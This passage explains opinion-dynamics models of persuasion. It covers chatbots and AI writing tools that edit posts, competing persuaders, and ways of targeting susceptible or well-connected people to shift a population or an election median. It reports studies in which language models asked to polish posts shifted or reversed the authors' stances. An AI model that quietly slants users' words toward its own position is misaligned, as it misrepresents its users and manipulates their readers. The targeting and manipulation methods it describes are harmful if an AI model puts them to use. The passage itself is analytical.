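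Unmoved friends also make David's shift fade faster after the persuader stops, but friends do not have this effect if they have moved as far as he has. If he gives 30% of his remaining weight to his friends, 4% of his shift is left after three steps when they haven't moved, and 12.5% when they have. The follow-up surveys of isolated participants may therefore underestimate how long opinions would stay changed if a chatbot persuaded whole communities.

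### When a persuader reaches part of the population

Most persuaders reach some people and miss others. Let φ be the share of people who hear the persuader, and suppose these people are scattered evenly through a large population of people like David. Those who don't hear it give all their remaining weight to friends. The average shift then settles at

12φ / (0.5 + 0.2φ)

| Share who hear the persuader | Their shift | Shift of everyone else | Average shift |
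|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 13.6 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 75% | 16.2 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 17.1 | – | 17.1 |

Each additional listener moves further than the previous ones did, but adds less to the average. Reaching the first 10% of the population adds 2.3 points, and reaching the last 10% adds only 1.3 because their friends have already moved them part of the way.

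The effect also depends on who the listeners talk to. If the 10% who hear the persuader talk only to one another, each of them shifts by 17.1 points, but nobody else moves, so the population average rises by only 1.7. If the listeners are scattered through the population, each of them shifts less, but they influence more people.

The table also shows that experiments within a community can underestimate the effect of persuading everyone. If researchers assign half of the members to a persuasive chatbot, the two groups will differ by only 10 points, because the control group also moves by 5. Persuading the whole community would produce a shift of 17.1 points. Researchers could avoid this underestimate by assigning whole communities to one group or the other. Online experiments with strangers prevent the chatbot's users from influencing the control group, but can't measure what happens when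 friends change their minds together.

These calculations treat everyone's friends as an average sample of the population. Wang, Xing and Johansson (2024) show in *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* that this kind of approximation can work for networks in which chance decides separately whether each pair of people is connected. As such a network grows, the final opinions get close to those on the average network, provided that stubborn people are well connected to everyone else. The two sets of opinions are closer when people are more stubborn.

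The proof requires a fairly dense network. In a population of 10,000, each person's expected number of connections must be at least about 74. Real friendships are also less random than the proof assumes, because two people who share a friend often know each other. The table is therefore a better guide to an audience spread across society than to one concentrated in a few close communities.

### Two persuaders with opposite aims

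A second persuader can reduce the average shift even though individual opinions still move. Suppose half the population hears a persuader at 100 and the other half hears one at 0, with everyone's anchor still at 40. If people's friendships don't depend on which persuader they hear, the two halves settle at 52.9 and 32.9. The average has risen by less than 3 points, but the two halves, which used to agree, are now 20 points apart. If friends hear the same persuader, the halves settle at 57.1 and 28.6, almost 29 points apart.

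The average opinion stays at 40 only if 40% of people hear the persuader at 100 and 60% hear the one at 0. The average position they hear from the persuaders then equals their anchor. For every 10 percentage points of the audience that switch to the persuader at 100, the average opinion rises by 2.9 points.

Out and colleagues analyse two media sources that divide a population in this way. One source is a fixed percentage above the average opinion, and the other is the same percentage below it. If everyone has the same number of friends and the audiences are equal, the average doesn't change. The researchers then study repeated rounds, in which anchors move as in the concatenated model and both sources reposition themselves around the new average.

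A small advantage can grow over repeated rounds. Suppose the average opinion is 50, one source is 20% above it and the other 20% below, everyone has 44 friends, and listeners give their source a sixth of their weight. If the upper source has 60% of the audience, the average rises by only 1.8 points in the first round, but after 15 rounds it exceeds 83 and the source has reached the end of the scale. With 51% of the audience, this takes 143 rounds.

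In simulations on a Facebook network of 4,039 people and a Wikipedia network of 7,115, the average opinion went to one end of the scale even when the sources had equal audiences, with one person removed to make the division exact. Which end it went to depended on the random assignment, probably because one source got slightly better-connected listeners.

This result depends on anchors that move completely and on sources that always stay ahead of the public. People in the model also have very little stubbornness. They give their anchor the same weight as a single friend, so someone with 44 friends has a θ of only about 0.02. A small audience advantage would have a much smaller effect on people with fixed anchors, like David.

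Persuaders may also respond to each other. *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* (Gentil and Bhaya, 2026) models several outside players who choose how hard to push opinions at each step. Each player wants opinions close to their own goal but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of their push. However much their goals conflict, there is always exactly one combination of pushes where no player could do better by changing only their own.

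Suppose an opinion would be at 40 without any push, and two players want it at 100 and 0. Each player's penalty for a push is the same as for an equally large distance from their goal. Alone, the player who wants 100 pushes by 30 points and gets the opinion to 70. With an opponent, that player pushes by 53 points, the opponent pushes back by 47, and the opinion ends up at 46.7. If the two minimised their combined penalty, each would push the opinion up by only 4 points, to 48. Competing doubles their combined penalty and leaves the opinion only 1.3 points lower than cooperating would.

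The players in this model only plan one step ahead, so the result doesn't describe a long campaign. But it suggests that average opinion can change little even when there is a lot of persuasion in both directions.

### An AI that edits what people tell each other

AI can also influence a network without arguing with anyone. If people use it to improve their posts, it can change the opinions their friends read. Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues study this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine language models posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts, and to keep the author's voice and meaning.

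The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts whose stance they knew. Most combinations of model and topic showed a significant bias. When Gemma 3 12B improved Twitter posts, it moved them toward support on every topic except atheism, where it moved them toward opposition. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B moved a feminist post from 0.70 to 0.97.

These estimates exclude posts whose stance the AI reversed, because authors would probably reject such an edit. The table shows how often two of the models reversed a post's stance.

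| Topic of the Twitter posts | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

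Some of these reversals may be scoring errors. The scoring method classified about 87% of the original Twitter posts correctly, and it might score a more polite or polished tone as support. But when Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views, the biases changed in the expected directions, so the scores must partly reflect the content.

A platform can also influence the bias through the instructions it gives its AI. The researchers tested the feature on X that asks Grok to explain a post, using 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's explanations supported a post's stance more often when the post was against abortion rights. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

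### How the bias spreads in the model

Tsirtsis and colleagues add the editing to the Friedkin-Johnsen update. People still return partway to their anchors, but they now hear edited versions of their friends' opinions. If f(x) is the edited version of opinion x, person i's next opinion is

xᵢ(t+1) = θᵢsᵢ + (1−θᵢ) × the weighted average of f(xⱼ(t)) over the people j whom i hears

The paper writes stubbornness as λ instead of θ. In the simplest case, the edit is linear:

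f(x) = mx + (1−m)ν

Here m is the weight on the original opinion and ν is the opinion the AI leaves unchanged. With m = 0.8 and ν = 100, the AI moves a post from 40 to 52.

An AI that edits everyone's posts therefore has the same effect as a persuader who argues for ν and gets a share 1−m of everyone's remaining weight. The paper compares the AI to an "invisible neighbor". Unlike a chatbot conversation, the edit changes the opinions of the people who read the post, so an experiment that surveyed only the AI's users would miss most of the effect.

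If x* is the list of final opinions without the AI, the equilibrium shift is

(1−m)(I − m(I−Θ)W)⁻¹(I−Θ)(ν1 − Wx*)

where 1 is a list of ones. The last bracket compares ν with what each person would hear from friends without the AI. The rest of the formula converts this difference into a direct effect on each reader and adds the effects that readers then have on one another.

The formula becomes simpler if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. Tsirtsis and colleagues then compare the average equilibrium shift with the one-off bias, which is how much the AI would change the average post if everyone wrote down their anchor. The ratio is

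(1−θ) / (θ + (1−θ)(1−m))

The ratio exceeds 1 only if m(1−θ) is greater than θ. When m = 0.8, stubbornness (θ) must be below 0.44. If stubbornness is 0.5 or more, the ratio is below 1 whatever m is. Students reported an average stubbornness of 0.64 in group discussions, which gives a ratio of 0.51 when m = 0.8.

The ratio can fall below 1 because it compares a change in opinions with a change in posts, and stubborn readers adopt only part of what they read. This doesn't mean that the effect on opinions shrinks over time. The equilibrium shift divided by the first shift in opinion is 1/(θ + (1−θ)(1−m)), which is the one-person multiplier with p = 1−m and is never below 1. The table shows both ratios for m = 0.8, an average anchor of 40 and ν = 100.

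| | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the average post | 12 points | 12 points |
| First shift in average opinion | 8.4 points | 4.8 points |
| Equilibrium shift | 19.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Equilibrium shift / bias in the post | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| Equilibrium shift / first shift in opinion | 2.27 | 1.47 |

With θ = 0.6, average opinion keeps moving after the first step but never moves as far as the AI moved the posts. Calling this "amplification" can therefore mislead unless we say what we are comparing the movement with.

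### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the model on parts of Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus, using the edits they had measured for Gemma instead of a straight line. The Twitter network has about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. A randomly chosen share of users always let the AI edit their posts, and the others never did.

When 60% of users did so, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, compared with where it would have been without AI. The shift was larger when people were less stubborn. It was largest when initial opinions were almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

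The ratio of 8.9 is the highest across many settings. In the linear version, a ratio that high would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The limit may not hold for the measured edits, because their average effect can be small on people's initial opinions and larger once those opinions have moved.

The researchers assumed the stubbornness values instead of estimating them. Several of the main simulations used an average of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across people. In the student discussions, the average was more than twice as high and the reported values varied much more.

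In one variant, people become less stubborn when the opinions they hear differ more from their anchor, and they use the AI less when their own opinion is more extreme. In simulations, average opinion moved further toward the AI's side when stubbornness fell less in response to disagreement, and when people with extreme opinions cut back more on using the AI. Both results are surprising, because we might expect the AI to have more influence when people are less stubborn and less influence when they use it less. The paper doesn't explain either result, so it is hard to know whether they would hold in other versions of the model.

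None of these simulations tested whether people change their opinions. The editing bias was measured in text, and the model assumes how readers respond to it. Real users might reject edits that misrepresent them, and readers might discount posts that sound like AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest a large study on an online platform to test this. LinkedIn has since dropped its tool for improving posts, one of the paper's main examples, after more than two years of use.

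### Choosing whom to persuade

A persuader who can't reach everyone may target people who are easy to move or who influence many others. In *Optimal Investment Strategies for Competing Camps in a Social Network* (2017), two camps at opposite ends of the scale decide how much to invest in influencing each person directly. The table shows what a single persuader would gain by targeting different people in a large population of people like David. The persuader gets the same share of each target's remaining weight (p = 0.4) and starts from the same 60-point gap. Attention is the total weight that other people give to the target, relative to the average person.

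| Target | θ | Attention | Target's shift | Total shift, including others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| Easily swayed person | 0.2 | 1 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Well-connected person | 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 132 |
| Well-connected, very stubborn person | 0.9 | 10 | 2.4 | 26.4 |

A person with a large following is a valuable target only if they can be persuaded. The very stubborn target gets ten times the average attention but is hardly more valuable than an average person. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* similarly finds that rankings of influential people change when they account for differences in susceptibility as well as network position.

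When two persuaders compete, their places in the network matter too. *Competitive Dynamics on Complex Networks* (2014) describes two competitors with fixed, opposite opinions in a group of ten. They tie in one version of the network, but one of them wins when only the strengths of some connections change.

A manipulator can also shift a group without persuading anyone to adopt a new view. In the original two-person example, Anna starts at 20 and ends at 33.3, while Ben starts at 80 and ends at 60. If a manipulator convinces Ben to stop listening to Anna, his stubbornness rises from 0.4 to 1 and he stays at 80. Anna then ends at 40 instead of 33.3, although the manipulator never argued with her. A chatbot that only reassures people who already agree with it could have this effect.

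In 2024, Ristache and colleagues tested the effect of changing the stubbornness of 50 chosen people in a Twitter network, using real opinions about the war in Ukraine. They measured how far final opinions were from the average initial opinion. The average squared distance could rise by 208% or fall by 51%, depending on whom they chose and how they changed those people's stubbornness.

In 2025, Ristache and colleagues looked at elections, where the median opinion shows which side has a majority. They proved that finding the best people to target, or even getting within a fixed factor of the best result, is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. But a manipulator doesn't need the best choice. In many of their tests on real data, simpler methods found a small group whose changed stubbornness shifted the median substantially.

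Both studies assume that the manipulator knows who listens to whom and how stubborn each person is. Researchers find both hard to estimate even for four people in a room, but a company that runs a social network or a popular chatbot would have much more data.
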